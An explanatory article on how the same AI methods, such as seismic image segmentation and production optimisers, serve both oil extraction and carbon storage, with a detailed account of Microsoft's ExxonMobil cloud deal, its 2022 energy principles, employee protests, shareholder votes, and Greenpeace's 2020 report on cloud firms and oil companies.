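# The same AI tools serving fossil fuel extraction and climate protection

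## How one AI method can serve both oil extraction and climate protection

Oil and gas companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find fuel underground, decide where to drill, and get more out of existing wells. They buy much of this technology from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon and, more recently, from AI laboratories such as OpenAI and the French firm Mistral. Many of these suppliers also run or fund AI projects that detect methane leaks, monitor ecosystems or support clean energy.

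Oil extraction and climate protection often share AI methods as well as suppliers. A system that analyzes images of rock or searches for the best valve setting works in much the same way whether the customer wants to extract oil or bury carbon dioxide (CO2). People set a different objective for each use, such as producing more oil or reducing leaks. So it matters who sets the objective and whether the supplier has any say in it.

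### The oil business and where AI enters it

The industry has three stages: upstream, which finds and extracts the fuel; midstream, which moves and stores it; and downstream, which refines and sells it. In *Counting own goals*, Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026) sorted the industry's digital tools by stage and by what buyers expect from them. Buyers usually expect midstream tools, such as pipeline surveillance, and downstream tools, such as refinery optimisation, to save money or avoid stoppages. The upstream list covers seismic imaging, reservoir simulation, drilling, production forecasts and maintenance. It is also the only list that includes improved recovery, which means bringing a larger share of a field's oil to the surface.

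The search for oil starts with survey crews sending sound waves into the ground. Each boundary between rock layers reflects part of the energy, and rows of sensors at the surface record the reflections. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, describe how software turns those recordings into a picture. The software needs an estimate of how fast sound travels at every point underground, and a poor estimate distorts the picture.

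Geologists then mark up the picture. Oil and gas rise through porous rock until something seals them in, forming what geologists call a trap. Tracing a buried river channel, for example, helps a company pinpoint a possible reservoir, according to *A foundation model enpowered by a multi-modal prompt engine* (2024). The marking is slow and experienced people disagree about it, and neural networks now do part of the work. Hofmann (2026), in *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions*, an article for the climate news site DeSmog, quotes Hege Skryseth, technology chief of the Norwegian company Equinor, telling investors that new seismic technology and AI had led to 27 oil discoveries on the Norwegian continental shelf. Skryseth credited reprocessed survey data and AI together, so AI's share is unknown.

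Once a company has chosen a site, it has to place the well and steer the drill. Geosteering means correcting the drill bit's path during drilling, using measurements from the hole, so that the well stays inside the layer that holds the oil. *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making in Geosteering* (2023) approaches this task with reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns from repeated trials which choices earn the highest reward. The paper also describes earlier studies that used reinforcement learning to choose how much water to inject into a field and how far to open the valves. When the well is producing, other models search sensor readings from pumps and compressors for patterns that tend to come before a breakdown, so that crews can make repairs in time and lose fewer days of production.

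It is hard to say how much of this is routine. Roussilhe and colleagues found many publications praising the gains but much less evidence of completed deployments. A 2024 industry review they rely on classed cloud computing and wellhead sensors as mature, and deep learning as a technology that companies were still scaling up.

### An oil trap or a store for carbon dioxide

Labeling seismic images is the simplest example of how one method can serve both oil extraction and climate protection. In this technique, called segmentation, a neural network takes a block of seismic data divided into small cells and labels each cell, for example as "fault" or "not fault". During training, a program compares the network's labels with the correct ones and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.

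Correct answers for training are hard to get because nobody can look at rock two kilometres down and check. Researchers therefore generate artificial geology on a computer, simulate the seismic picture it would produce, and train on the pairs. *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (Dou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this research, treats a 2019 system called FaultSeg3D as the turning point. FaultSeg3D learned from only about 200 artificial volumes and then found faults in several real surveys. Nothing in that training concerns oil, and the review names both hydrocarbon exploration and the assessment of CO2 storage sites as uses for such methods.

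Oil companies and companies that store CO2 need similar information because both look for a porous layer of rock under a seal, either one that has held oil in or one that will hold CO2 in. But they can draw opposite conclusions from the same feature, such as a gas chimney, which is a vertical zone of disturbed rock through which fluid has moved upward. Truong and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 400 image pairs for training networks to find chimneys. They explain that a chimney often points an oil company to a trap filled with gas or oil, though it may also be a drilling hazard, while for a storage operator it is a possible leak. The network's output, a mask over part of an image, is the same for both.

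In this case the objective depends on what the user does with the map, not on the network. Newer systems also let the user choose the task. For *Geological Everything Model 3D* (2025), Dou, Wu and colleagues, including one at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained one model on more than 500 real seismic volumes and then taught it to follow prompts. A geologist sketches a boundary on one slice, or supplies measurements from a single well, and the model extends the pattern through the whole volume. The user can switch from salt bodies to channels to rock properties with a new prompt, without retraining the model. The paper gives energy exploration and carbon storage as reasons to want such a tool.

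A storage project that borrows a network from oil exploration gets a good start but still needs a fair amount of further work. Dou and colleagues conclude in a 2026 review that, of the main interpretation tasks, only fault detection has come close to stable large-scale use, and that most models still need tuning for each new survey. One seismic signal can also fit several different geologies.

### More barrels or less fuel burned

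An optimiser makes the role of the objective easier to see, because somebody has to write it down. Most of the systems in this field have two parts. The first is a model that predicts what will happen under given settings. The second is a search that tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score. Write *x* for the settings, *f(x)* for the predicted result and *J* for the score. The search then looks for

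*x\** = the *x* that maximises *J(f(x))*, among the settings the equipment allows.

Data and physics determine *f*. A person chooses *J*.

*A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (Miao, Vendetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ExxonMobil's engineers set up to increase production from the company's wells in the Bakken, a shale formation centred on North Dakota. Many wells there rely on gas lift, in which the operator pumps gas into the well to make the column of fluid lighter and easier to raise. Adding gas increases oil output up to a point, beyond which friction reduces it. Each week, a machine-learning model forecasts how each well's output will vary with the amount of gas injected. A search algorithm then divides the available gas among the wells that share a compressor to maximise their total production within the compressor's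 capacity.

A pilot on about 30 wells raised production by more than 5% on average. ExxonMobil has run the system on more than 200 wells since March 2023. Among the roughly 50 wells that the system had adjusted at least once, the average gain was about 7%. These figures come from ExxonMobil itself, and Miao and colleagues do not explain how they separated the gain from the steady decline in production that is normal for such wells.

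The same method can also cut emissions. In *Improving Energy Efficiency of Oil Platforms Through Optimal Loading of Diesel Generators*, Boodhoo, Triguero and colleagues (2026) used 18 months of data from a floating oil platform off Scotland. Their model predicts how much diesel the platform burns for a given division of the electrical load among four generators, and they search for the division that burns least. This saved 27%, or about 24,000 litres a day, compared with the worst combinations of loads. The saving compared with ordinary operation is probably much smaller. With a model that predicts the flared volume, an operator could also use the method to reduce flaring, the burning of gas that a platform cannot use or sell.

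Burning 24,000 litres of diesel releases about 65 tonnes of CO2, roughly as much as burning 150 barrels of oil. If an optimiser raised output by 1% on a platform that pumps tens of thousands of barrels a day, burning the extra oil would release more CO2 than the diesel saving avoids.

Research on well control offers a closer pair. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) scores each plan by the total oil it produces, and leaves balancing production against other goals to future work. *Optimization of geological carbon storage operations with multimodal latent dynamic model* (2024) scores plans for injecting CO2 by the money they make. Each tonne stored avoids a $50 carbon tax and costs $35 to capture and store, which leaves $15 before the cost of treating the salt water that comes up. These prices can change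 without changing the predictive model, because it only forecasts flows and the value is calculated in a later step. If the tax were below $35, the best plan by this score would be to inject nothing, so the lawmakers who set the tax partly determine which plan is chosen.

Sometimes the same researchers adapt a method from oil extraction to carbon storage. *A deep-learning-based surrogate model for data assimilation in dynamic subsurface flow problems* (2019) introduced a network that replaces slow simulations of an oil reservoir and forecasts how much oil and water its wells will produce. In *Deep-learning-based coupled flow-geomechanics surrogate model for CO2 sequestration*, Tang, Ju and Durlofsky (2021) extended this work to CO2 storage. They kept the design, retrained it on 2,000 simulated storage sites, and added a forecast of how far the ground above would shift, since too much pressure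 can crack the rock that seals in the CO2.

### Who sets the objective

An oil company usually gets AI through a chain of suppliers. One makes the chips, another rents out computers through the cloud, a third trains a model, and a fourth may build a custom tool, meaning software or a model adapted to one customer or one industry task. The suppliers and the oil company differ greatly in how much power they have over the objective.

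Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first used for video games and now do most of the computing for AI. In 2006 the chipmaker NVIDIA released CUDA, software that lets programmers run other calculations on GPUs, and the oil industry started using it at once. That December, Oil IT Journal's *Headwave to trial NVIDIA CUDA* reported on a seismic software firm that had adopted it early. In NVIDIA's interview series *CUDA Spotlight*, Paulo Souza of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras recalls moving seismic imaging onto GPUs from 2006 and getting up to ten times the performance for the money. Deschizeaux and Blanc, two specialists at a seismic company, write in *Imaging Earth's Subsurface Using CUDA* that the main purpose of such imaging is to show the industry where the oil is.

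In 2007 NVIDIA was already promoting its graphics chips (GPUs) for work ranging from molecular biology to oil exploration. Reverse time migration, one of the leading seismic imaging methods, runs recorded echoes backward through a model of the ground. According to NVIDIA, it made no economic sense until GPUs cut the computing time in the early 2010s. Roussilhe and colleagues hypothesize that early sales to oil companies may in turn have helped NVIDIA grow beyond games, but the evidence so far is mostly about timing.

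A cloud company knows who its customers are and can refuse them, but it does not have to know what their software maximises. ExxonMobil, for example, deployed its Bakken system through the cloud, but ExxonMobil's own engineers wrote the system's objective.

The customer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model sold for many uses, sets the objective with each instruction. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests and can write conditions into the contract, but it does not choose the task. The supplier of a custom tool, however, has to know what the tool is for in order to build it. To build a system that ranks drilling sites, for example, the supplier has to turn "a good site" into data and a score. The supplier has more influence than any other outside party, but when an oil company builds its own tool, no outside party is involved at this stage.

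The customer still decides whether to act on the recommendations. In the Bakken, they appear on a dashboard, and engineers judge whether a gain is worth the risk of disrupting an unreliable compressor.

National accounts give a rough idea of how much the oil and gas industry buys from the digital sector. Roussilhe and colleagues traced sales between industries from 2000 to 2022 and found that about 2% of the digital sector's sales went to oil and gas. In 2022, oil and gas bought more than four times as much from the digital sector as renewable and nuclear energy did. The categories are broad (the digital sector includes postal services and printing, and oil and gas includes gas-fired power stations), and sales figures cannot show how the purchases were used.

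### What oil companies ask for

Oil companies seldom publish the objectives they give their systems, so outsiders depend on people who know the industry. In December 2025, the German Informatics Society published *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment by Schön, Hoffmann and Becker. Its case study of oil and gas is based on two interviews, one with an academic petroleum engineer and one with an academic expert on climate technology policy.

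The engineer and the policy expert both accepted that AI has environmental uses in the industry, such as detecting methane leaks, but thought it mainly serves to increase and speed up extraction. The engineer said the central aims of AI investment are improving production, optimising it and managing reservoirs. In one example the engineer gave, India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation drilled at three sites picked by an AI system, and all three were productive. The engineer added that a system set to find reserves works within oil and gas constraints and does not account for environmental effects unless someone includes them. The policy expert's main worry was that AI keeps oil companies competitive for longer, partly by lowering their costs.

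Interviews with two people cannot establish what an industry does, and Schön and colleagues rule out general claims from theirs, which they meant as illustrations of a framework drawn from other literature. The policy expert also told them that investigators often have little evidence beyond promotional videos and the occasional interview. The interviewees' account does fit a review of research on oil platforms by Boodhoo and colleagues, who found that most studies aimed to produce more oil and few looked at the energy the platform itself uses.

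### Counting the emissions

AI affects the climate in three ways that are easy to confuse. *Operational emissions* are the greenhouse gases from running AI, mainly from the electricity data centers use. *Enabled emissions* are the extra gases released because AI made more fossil fuel production possible or profitable; Roussilhe and colleagues call them added emissions. *Avoided emissions* are gases that are not released because AI improved clean energy, efficiency or leak repair.

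A meter can record the first kind. The other two are comparisons with what would have happened without the AI, so they depend on the baseline one assumes. The diesel study's 27% saving, for example, is relative to the worst division of loads, and the figure would be different relative to the platform's usual practice.

Companies often report a fourth quantity, emissions intensity, which is emissions per unit of output, such as a barrel of oil. It can fall while total emissions rise. For example, a hypothetical oil field produces 100,000 barrels a day. Extracting each barrel releases 20 kg of CO2, and burning it releases about 430 kg, close to the US Environmental Protection Agency figure that Roussilhe and colleagues use. The operator then adopts AI, which cuts extraction emissions to 16 kg per barrel and raises output by 5%.

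| Invented example | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, barrels a day | 100,000 | 105,000 | +5,000 |
| CO2 from production, kg per barrel | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| CO2 from production, tonnes a day | 2,000 | 1,680 | −320 |
| CO2 from burning the oil, tonnes a day | 43,000 | 45,150 | +2,150 |
| Total, tonnes a day | 45,000 | 46,830 | +1,830 |

The operator can truthfully announce that its emissions intensity has fallen by a fifth and its production emissions by 16%, but total emissions, including those from burning the oil, have risen by 4%. Burning accounts for so much of a barrel's CO2 that a small increase in output, about 0.9% in this example, cancels a large gain in efficiency.

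The 5,000 extra barrels from this field may not all add to the world's oil use, because they could lower the price slightly and displace some of another producer's oil. Suppose the displaced oil emits 450 kg a barrel in total, as this field's oil did at the start. Total emissions would then fall only if the extra barrels displaced more than about 4,070 others, or 81% of their own number. The true share depends on how buyers and rival producers respond to the price. Nobody can work out that share from the field's own accounts, so any estimate of AI's worldwide effect has to assume a figure for it.

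The supplier's emissions accounts are no more helpful. Companies report emissions from their supply chains and from the use of the products they sell under Scope 3. The policy expert in the German assessment complained that technology companies with climate-neutrality goals exclude their services to oil and gas from Scope 3. If the invented field's operator had bought its AI from such a company, the supplier's figures would not include the 1,830 tonnes a day.

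## Microsoft, ExxonMobil and the 2022 rules for energy customers

In February 2019 Microsoft agreed to supply ExxonMobil with cloud and AI tools for its wells in the Permian Basin, an oil region in western Texas and southeastern New Mexico. ExxonMobil said how much extra fuel it expected from the software, which oil companies seldom do. In January 2020 Microsoft promised to become "carbon negative". Some of its employees compared that promise with its oil deals, and their campaign helped bring about the rules that Microsoft published in 2022 for its work with energy companies.

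### What ExxonMobil bought

ExxonMobil announced the deal in a press release on 22 February 2019. Its subsidiary XTO Energy would use Microsoft's cloud to collect data from its Permian operations. XTO had more than 1.6 million acres there, holding an estimated 9.5 billion barrels of oil and gas. ExxonMobil called it the largest oil and gas acreage ever to use cloud technology. The companies did not disclose the price, according to AOG Digital's *Exxon, Microsoft Ink Cloud Computing Deal for U.S. Shale* (2019).

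ExxonMobil wanted to make faster and better decisions about drilling, where to send staff, and well completions (the work that prepares a drilled well for production). Microsoft would supply its cloud platform, Azure; its business software, Dynamics 365; machine learning; and "internet of things" technology, which connects sensors and other equipment to a network. ExxonMobil could add other firms' products, including AI algorithms for analysing drilling data.

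ExxonMobil expected the tools to support production growth of "as much as 50,000 oil-equivalent barrels per day by 2025" and to help bring in billions of dollars over ten years. Oil-equivalent barrels combine oil and gas by energy content. The company also hoped to find and repair leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, but it gave no figure for this goal. It wrote that better access to emissions data could further reduce response times. The same readings can be used for both production and leak repair.

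### The system in the field

Microsoft's *XTO Energy taps into IoT and the cloud to optimize operations* (2021), a customer case study, describes the system two years later. Permian wells are often many miles apart and have poor phone reception. Before the project, technicians typically drove from well to well, wrote down readings by hand and uploaded them at the central office at the end of the day.

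XTO already had sensors on its wells for temperature, pressure and flow. Roussilhe and colleagues list sensors among what Microsoft supplied, but XTO's staff describe connecting existing ones. A small computer at the site now collects the readings and sends them to Azure, where software processes them on arrival and stores them. Many of the devices run on solar power and some lose their connection more than 50 times a day, so XTO designed the system to capture the data anyway and send it on. Engineers can then chart how any well has behaved over time. Dashboards in Dynamics 365 show them the whole basin, and XTO was adding a function that automatically issues a work order when a well needs attention.

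Dustin Rose, an XTO superintendent, said this let field staff see first thing in the morning which wells had problems and have them running again within an hour. Before, he said, it might have taken a day or two just to learn which wells were down.

Most of this is data collection and display. In May 2021 XTO still had AI and machine learning "on its technology roadmap", although its engineers were already using analytics on the stored data to work out where to drill and how to boost production. Their plans included self-adjusting pumps and gas-lift equipment. Some plans could also have saved energy, such as injecting less gas into gas-lift wells and driving fewer miles.

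Five people at XTO built the system from scratch in about a year, using standard Microsoft products and support from Microsoft. The customer, not Microsoft, decided what the tool was for. ExxonMobil's staff openly say in a promotional video on Microsoft's website that they want to produce oil and gas more efficiently while "trying to increase volumes multiple times over".

### What 50,000 barrels a day would emit

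Fifty thousand barrels a day is 18.25 million barrels a year. Burning it all would release roughly 7.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year, at about 0.43 tonnes a barrel.

This is an upper estimate, since ExxonMobil wrote "as much as" and part of the output is gas, which releases about 0.31 tonnes for the same amount of energy. Some of the new oil would also displace oil from other producers. Roussilhe and colleagues estimate 6.7 million tonnes for 2025 because they assume the extra production is down 15% of the time. They consider their estimate conservative because shale oil takes more energy to extract than conventional oil, but they make no deduction for gas or displaced oil.

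They compare the result with two versions of Microsoft's reported emissions for 2024. The market-based total, 15.5 million tonnes, credits Microsoft for the clean electricity it buys under contract. The location-based total, 25.1 million tonnes, uses the average emissions of the grids that supply its buildings.

| Assumption about the extra output | CO2 a year, million tonnes | Share of Microsoft's market-based total | Share of its location-based total |
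|---|---|---|---|
| All oil, every day of the year | 7.8 | 50% | 31% |
| One third gas (an invented share) | 7.1 | 46% | 28% |
| All oil, with 15% downtime (Roussilhe and colleagues) | 6.7 | 43% | 27% |

Under any of these assumptions, one contract would enable emissions equal to more than a quarter of all the emissions Microsoft reports. Roussilhe and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Scope 3 figures would not normally include these enabled emissions.

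Critics of the deal have compared its emissions with other quantities, and the percentages vary widely. Microsoft employees calculated in 2021 that the deal could enable emissions of up to 640% of the carbon that the company aimed to remove from the air that year. The tonnage is similar to that behind the 50% figure, but the percentage is much higher because the removal target was small, roughly a million tonnes.

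### Whether the tools raised ExxonMobil's output

All these figures depend on ExxonMobil's forecast, which was made on the day of the deal and is weak evidence of what happened afterwards. The press release ends with a warning that actual production rates, efficiency gains and emission reductions could differ from the forecast.

Most of the large growth in ExxonMobil's Permian output since 2019 has causes other than software. XTO planned to extract a million barrels a day there in 2024, according to Roussilhe and colleagues, so even the full 50,000 barrels would be only 5% of the total. Growth in a shale field comes mainly from new wells. Staale Gjervik, XTO's president, told Microsoft that the company planned to drill thousands of them over the coming decade, and described Azure as a way to keep up with that pace. ExxonMobil also raised its output by buying Pioneer Natural Resources, one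 of the basin's largest producers, in 2024.

A better test is whether XTO's wells produced more than they would have without the tools. They very likely produced somewhat more. A crew that learns of a breakdown in the morning instead of two days later gets the well running sooner, and some of these wells can produce thousands of barrels a day. But most of the oil left in the rock during a stoppage can be recovered later, so quick repairs mainly bring production forward. Better well placement can increase total production by recovering oil that nobody would otherwise have reached. Lower costs can do the same if they make a poor site worth drilling. A gain in barrels per day does not show how much of the oil would otherwise never have been produced, and the CO2 calculations above treat all of it as extra.

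XTO connected its wells in stages, which would have allowed a fairly simple comparison:

effect of the tools = change in output at connected wells − change in output at similar wells not yet connected

The two groups of wells would have to be alike in age, rock and equipment. If XTO connected its best wells first, the difference in output could come from the geology rather than the software. The 2021 case study reports the hours that field staff saved, but it includes no such comparison and no figure for extra barrels. The nearest evidence is the Bakken pilot of ExxonMobil's gas-lift optimiser, which showed a gain of more than 5%, but that gain may not hold in the Permian, a different field.

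Roussilhe and colleagues calculated the emissions that would result if the gain announced in the XTO case came true. They describe the case as a snapshot that cannot establish a general causal link, and they think settling the matter would take much more detailed historical and economic research. They consider that research urgent because of the size of the possible emissions.

Even proof that the tools raised output would not show how much difference Microsoft made. Brian Khoury, who supervised the data system at XTO, said the company had evaluated several cloud providers and on-premises systems before choosing Microsoft. If Microsoft had refused, XTO could probably have built something similar elsewhere, though perhaps later or less well. However, Khoury gave reasons for preferring Microsoft, including its willingness to work closely with XTO on technical problems.

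### The climate pledge and the staff memo

In January 2020 Microsoft pledged to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon from the air each year than it emits, and to remove by 2050 everything it had emitted since 1975. Microsoft had been the "digital transformation partner" of an international petroleum technology conference in Saudi Arabia that closed the day before the announcement, according to *Microsoft won’t save the planet*, an article by reddmonitor in a newsletter critical of carbon offsetting.

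The two activities did not formally conflict, because the pledge covered Microsoft's own carbon accounts, which did not include the extra oil. An investigation by the climate news site Grist, also published by Drilled, draws on internal documents and interviews with former staff to trace objections inside the company. In 2017 two employees, Holly Alpine and Drew Wilkinson, organised a small group of colleagues interested in sustainability, which grew into the Sustainability Connected Community and had nearly 10,000 members by late 2023. At a staff meeting in September 2019, an employee asked chief executive Satya Nadella whether helping to extract more fossil fuel was an ethical use of Microsoft's technology. Nadella answered that oil companies were investing in the energy transition.

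The 2020 pledge quieted the critics for almost two years. Wilkinson remembers colleagues deciding to wait and see what the company would do. Microsoft paid for carbon removal and extended the internal fee it charges its divisions for their emissions, but it also announced a series of new partnerships to cut oil companies' costs and raise their production.

In late 2021 a small group of Microsoft employees sent the company's leaders an eight-page memo. They argued that Microsoft's custom work for the oil industry was "enabling far more emissions than we offset or remove". The group included Holly Alpine, who ran a program for environmental projects near the company's data centers, and her husband, Will Alpine, a product manager on its AI platform.

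The group had also looked at the customers' public statements. According to reddmonitor, citing the climate newsletter Heated, none of the 50 oil and gas companies Microsoft worked with claimed to be using its cloud or AI to move away from fossil fuels. BP spoke of investing in "more oil and gas", Chevron of new shale wells, and ExxonMobil of improving "exploration success". Such statements are an imperfect guide to how the companies used the tools, since oil companies write many of them for investors who want growth. Still, a company using AI to leave the oil business would have had good reason to announce it. ExxonMobil's release did mention methane leaks, but repairing leaks makes oil production cleaner and does not replace it.

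The memo contained more than a dozen recommendations. The employees wanted Microsoft to measure the emissions that its technology adds or avoids, support policies consistent with 1.5°C of warming, and stop developing custom tools aimed at increasing oil extraction. They did not ask it to drop oil companies as customers. Holly Alpine explains in *I loved my job at Microsoft, but I had to resign* (2024) that the group accepted that the world still depended on oil. Under their proposal, ExxonMobil could have kept renting computers and buying office software, but Microsoft's engineers would not have helped it design a system for finding oil.

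In December 2021 Holly Alpine and two colleagues presented the memo to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Lucas Joppa, then its chief environmental officer. Alpine told Grist that Smith agreed with most of the recommendations and seemed surprised that the company's principles for responsible AI did not already cover the environment. Smith offered to set up a small team on the subject. A former employee familiar with those principles said Microsoft looked into the idea but never acted on it. Microsoft and Joppa declined to comment on the meeting.

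### The energy principles, clause by clause

On 10 March 2022, Microsoft published four principles in *Working toward a net zero future*. Alpine says staff heard that the employees' campaign had helped bring them about.

Under the first principle, Microsoft will increase its engineering investment in low- and zero-carbon energy. The examples include renewables, nuclear power and managing electricity grids, but also technologies that reduce emissions from fossil fuel operations. Microsoft set no amount or date for the increase, and did not promise that this work would grow faster than its oil business.

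The second commits Microsoft to helping all its customers develop "effective" net zero commitments, through advice and technical expertise. Net zero means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing an amount equal to what remains. Customers can decline this help without losing anything.

The third principle guarantees that Microsoft will keep selling its commercially available software and cloud services to everyone, including energy companies. It names Azure and Dynamics 365, both of which were part of the Permian deal.

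Only the fourth principle sets a condition. Microsoft "may" provide engineering help in developing "specialized services for subsurface exploration and extraction of fossil fuels" to energy customers that have publicly committed to net zero by 2050 or sooner. The same condition applies to free product subscriptions for energy customers. A company without such a target can still buy Microsoft's products at the normal price and have its own staff, or another firm, build the extraction tool.

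XTO's five-person team built its Permian system from standard products. If the 2022 principles had existed in 2019, Microsoft could therefore have sold XTO nearly everything it used, whether or not ExxonMobil had a net zero target. The net zero condition might have applied to some of the help from Microsoft's engineers, but even that is unclear, because a system for monitoring wells and dispatching repair crews may not count as a specialised subsurface service. The condition does not cover refining, pipelines or trading.

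The required target is also narrow, covering only emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2). Emissions from burning the oil after it is sold fall under Scope 3, which according to Drilled can exceed 85% of an oil company's total. In the earlier example of an invented oil field, a qualifying target would cover the 2,000 tonnes of CO2 a day from production but not the 43,000 tonnes from burning the oil. The operator could double its output and still meet the target, as long as it reduced emissions at its own site. ExxonMobil had announced an ambition of this kind for its operated assets in January 2022, two months before Microsoft published the principles.

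Microsoft did not explain how it would check a customer's target. The published text requires a public commitment but no interim goals or evidence of progress. It also does not cover customers that later weaken or abandon a target. Bill Weihl, a former sustainability director at Google and Facebook who now runs the advocacy group ClimateVoice, told Grist that a 2050 target with no intermediate steps is "essentially meaningless". Microsoft declined to respond to the criticism.

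In November 2022 employees questioned Darryl Willis, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's energy business, who acknowledged "a lack of standards" around the net zero requirement. He said that including the emissions from burning fuel would be "hard" but that people recognised it as necessary. He also promised the staff updates on the requirement, a breakdown of the division's revenue from oil and gas extraction through to clean energy, a count of the people working on each, and a plan for shifting the revenue towards low-carbon work. According to Alpine, the staff had received none of this a year later. In December 2023 energy executives told Alpine that defining net zero for customers was not Microsoft's responsibility, because no global standard existed.

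Neither Microsoft's announcement nor Grist's long account of the campaign mentions any contract that Microsoft refused under the principles. The company may have turned work down privately, or oil companies without a target may not have asked. Outsiders can't tell whether the fourth principle has ever led Microsoft to refuse a contract, and the company declined to give Grist more information about how it applies the standard.

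In another post that month, Microsoft described the policy more loosely, saying it would "partner most closely" with energy customers that have a 2050 goal, which sounds more like a preference than a ban. The principles do accept the employees' argument that a supplier may treat extraction tools its own engineers help build differently from products it sells to everyone. But the condition depends on the customer's target rather than the tool's purpose, so Microsoft engineers can still help write a program meant only to increase oil production if the buyer has promised to run a cleaner oil field by 2050.

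### The Alpines leave

Holly Alpine resigned on 24 January 2024 in an email to Smith, Nadella and other executives, which she also wrote on behalf of a colleague. The last straw was a blog post in which a Microsoft technical architect praised Azure for "unlocking previously inaccessible reserves". She wrote that the work to maximise oil production was "negating all of our good work". Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, replied the next day that the company continued to uphold the energy principles and that the employee group had helped shape them.

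Will Alpine also left. reddmonitor reports that he had worked on AI tools for climate-friendly uses and had great difficulty finding companies that used them. The Alpines later founded a campaign group, Enabled Emissions.

That September the journalist Karen Hao published an article in The Atlantic drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees and executives. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Pushes AI For Climate Solutions While Marketing To Oil Giants*, Microsoft had marketed its AI to companies such as ExxonMobil and Chevron as a powerful way to find new reserves and maximise production. One of the documents, Futurism reported, was a sales presentation from 2022, the year Microsoft published its energy principles.

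Sales material is good evidence of what a seller knows about a product's use, though not of how well the product works, because sellers have every reason to exaggerate. Microsoft pitched higher oil production to these customers, so it could hardly claim not to know what they were maximising. Holly Alpine writes that colleagues talked about finding oil as the most significant use of generative AI in the industry, and that after 2020 Microsoft largely left such goals out of its public communications while the work continued. Alpine campaigns against these contracts, but Hao's documents support the account on this point.

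### Shareholder votes and Microsoft's replies

After leaving, the Alpines tried to influence Microsoft as shareholders. In 2024 the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow submitted a proposal on their behalf (As You Sow, *Microsoft faces shareholder vote over controversial role in producing advanced technologies*, 2024). In it, they asked Microsoft to report on the risks to the company of providing AI and other advanced technology for new oil and gas development. The board recommended a vote against the proposal (Data Center Dynamics, *Microsoft shareholders reject proposal calling to address links with fossil fuel companies*). It won 9.71% of the vote that December (*Report on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas*, in the database of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network).

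The Alpines tried again in 2025 with slightly different wording. PRI's *Report on AI and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas Development* gives the text, which asked about "climate and financial risks" and covered all oil and gas production instead of only new development. The proposal cited a 2022 study that found Microsoft held nearly 60% of the oil and gas industry's cloud contracts, and analyses in which two of these contracts had a greater effect on emissions than Microsoft's reported footprint. In a letter to the Financial Times, the Alpines put the effect of two contracts, with ExxonMobil and Chevron, at 300% of Microsoft's annual emissions. ExxonMobil's forecast for the Permian can account for only about 50 of those percentage points, so the rest depends on the Chevron contract or on a different way of counting.

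Support fell slightly, to 8.75%, according to the official results (Microsoft, 2025), with about 448 million shares voted for the report and 4.67 billion against. At the same meeting, 26% voted for a report on how well Microsoft checks that customers do not use its technology to violate human rights. Shareholders were evidently more willing to ask how customers use Microsoft's products when the concern was human rights than when it was oil extraction. Both proposals asked only for a report and would not have restricted whom Microsoft could sell to.

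Microsoft's public replies have become shorter. In 2024 a spokesperson told Grist that the energy transition is complex, that technology can help the industry decarbonise, and that the company has to balance today's energy needs against future technologies. Microsoft had no comment when Fortune published Holly Alpine's essay that September. About four years after the memo, Heated asked the company for evidence that its work with fossil fuel companies was helping them decarbonise. According to reddmonitor, the company replied, "Microsoft has nothing to share." Its responsible AI principles still did not mention the environment then.

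Microsoft still sells AI to oil producers, including agents for ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Its shareholders next meet on 8 December 2026. The human rights proposal is on the ballot again, and its filers hold almost four times as much Microsoft stock as in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). As You Sow has taken up AI's electricity use. Its June 2026 filing, *Microsoft Corp* (2026), concerns a climate transition plan for Microsoft's AI data centers and therefore addresses the company's operational emissions.

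## How Google and Amazon answered the 2020 Greenpeace report

In May 2020, the environmental group Greenpeace published a report on the business that Microsoft, Google and Amazon do with oil companies. The same month, Google promised to stop building custom AI for oil and gas extraction, regardless of the customer. Microsoft's 2022 rules, by contrast, allow some engineering help only for oil companies with a net zero target. Amazon, the largest of the three cloud companies, appears to have set no limit like Google's, although some of its employees have asked for one since 2019.

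### Fourteen deals from public material

Greenpeace's *Oil in the Cloud* (2020) describes 14 relationships between cloud companies and the oil and gas industry and sorts them by stage of production. Google and Microsoft seemed to supply the most machine learning and heavy computing upstream. The oil services company Schlumberger, for example, ran its seismic software on Google's cloud. Microsoft had contracts at every stage, including one with a Canadian pipeline operator. Greenpeace placed Amazon's contracts midstream and downstream, mainly in pipelines, shipping and storage.

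The sorting is not quite consistent. Greenpeace also writes that all three companies have contracts that help with exploration or production, and its Amazon example from the Permian Basin is upstream. Shell had hired Novi Labs to try out AI software for planning wells, which Novi Labs ran on Amazon's cloud. This counts as Amazon's oil business only if one includes the customers of Amazon's customers.

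Greenpeace worked mostly from press releases and customer stories published by the companies. These are good evidence of what a deal was for. When Google expanded its work with Schlumberger in 2019, for example, a Google Cloud president said the two would give exploration and production customers the technologies they needed. But publicity seldom gives the price of a contract or shows whether a tool got past the trial stage or changed a field's output. Relying on it also over-represents companies that publicise more of their deals. Greenpeace did not claim its list was complete, so the 14 deals are not a reliable guide to how the business divides between the three suppliers.

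This kind of public evidence can also disappear. All three companies had already changed their "oil and gas" web pages to "energy" pages as criticism grew. Oil IT Journal's *Google quits AI for oil and gas* called the report extraordinarily well documented and suggested that oil companies might now hesitate to publicise their computing expertise.

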